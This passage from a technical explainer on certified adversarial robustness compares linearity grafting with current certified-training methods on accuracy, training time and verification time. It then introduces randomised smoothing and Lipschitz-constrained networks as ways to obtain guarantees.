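Grafting starts from adversarial training, which needs no bounds, so it may produce certifiable networks without the long schedule of certified training. Chen and colleagues tested this on the small network CNN-B at ε = 2/255. Training and grafting took 1.13 hours, compared with 16.26 hours for certified training. The grafted network also had higher verified accuracy (50.4% against about 47.6%) and higher standard accuracy (74.1% against 58.0%).

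Their certified baseline was a method from 2020, which predates both the shorter schedules and the mixed losses. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025), which introduced the later variant of grafting, makes a more up-to-date comparison on the same network. The times in this table come from a single A6000 graphics card, and the grafted network is the version without the slope loss.

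| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Verified accuracy | Verification time per image | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.5% | 4.5 s | 77 min |
| MTL-IBP | 71.5% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 17.3 s | 183 min |
| CTBench recipe | 71.0% | 61.1% | 58.3% | 6.9 s | 184 min |
| Grafting | 73.2% | 57.2% | 51.6% | 29.4 s | 39 min |

This comparison is fairer because it compares grafting with current methods. Grafting's advantage in training time shrinks from a factor of 14 to less than 5, and its verified accuracy is now 6.7 points lower instead of higher. Its standard accuracy remains higher, by 2.2 points. Grafting still beats pure interval training on all three accuracies in half the time.

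Han and Kim do not state whether the 39 minutes include the adversarial training of the starting network. That step took about 23 minutes in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so grafting would still take much less training time if it were added.

However, longer verification can cancel out the time saved in training. The verification times exclude images that the network misclassifies or on which an attack succeeds. Out of 1,000 test images, this leaves roughly 570 for the grafted network, which take about 4.7 hours to verify, and 610 for the CTBench network, which take about 1.2 hours. Training and verification together take about 5.3 hours with grafting and 4.2 hours with the CTBench recipe.

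The version with the slope loss has almost the same standard accuracy as the CTBench network (71.1%), so the two are easy to compare. Han and Kim certified the slope-loss version on 52.0% of the images, 6.3 points fewer than the CTBench network, and verification took 14.3 seconds per image.

Grafting is therefore most useful to someone who already has an adversarially trained network, or who lacks the resources for certified training and needs to certify only a few inputs. On current evidence, certified training is the better choice for the highest verified accuracy. Han and Kim suggest combining the two methods but leave this to future work.

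### Guarantees without relaxing individual neurons

Randomised smoothing replaces the network with a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if this class has probability p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 1.16. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for very large networks, but it covers only the smoothed classifier. Since p has to be estimated from samples, each certificate requires many runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong. The method is also poorly suited to perturbation balls in which every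 pixel can change by up to ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the corners of such a ball are at a Euclidean distance of ε√3072 from its centre, which is 0.43 for ε = 2/255 and 1.74 for ε = 8/255. The best results that Mao and colleagues cite for an adaptive form of smoothing are 51.98% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, compared with 64.41% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP.

Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how fast the scores can change. One design uses weight matrices that preserve Euclidean length and replaces the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups. No score can then differ between two inputs by more than the Euclidean distance between them, so a margin of m guarantees the same answer within a distance of m/2. This certificate is deterministic, applies to the network itself and requires running the network only once. A margin of 1 gives a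 radius of 0.5, enough to cover the CIFAR-10 ball for ε = 2/255 but not the one for 8/255. But the limit applies everywhere, including between classes, where a sharp change in the scores would help. Han and Kim note that tighter Lipschitz constraints reduce the range of functions a network can express, and with it standard accuracy.
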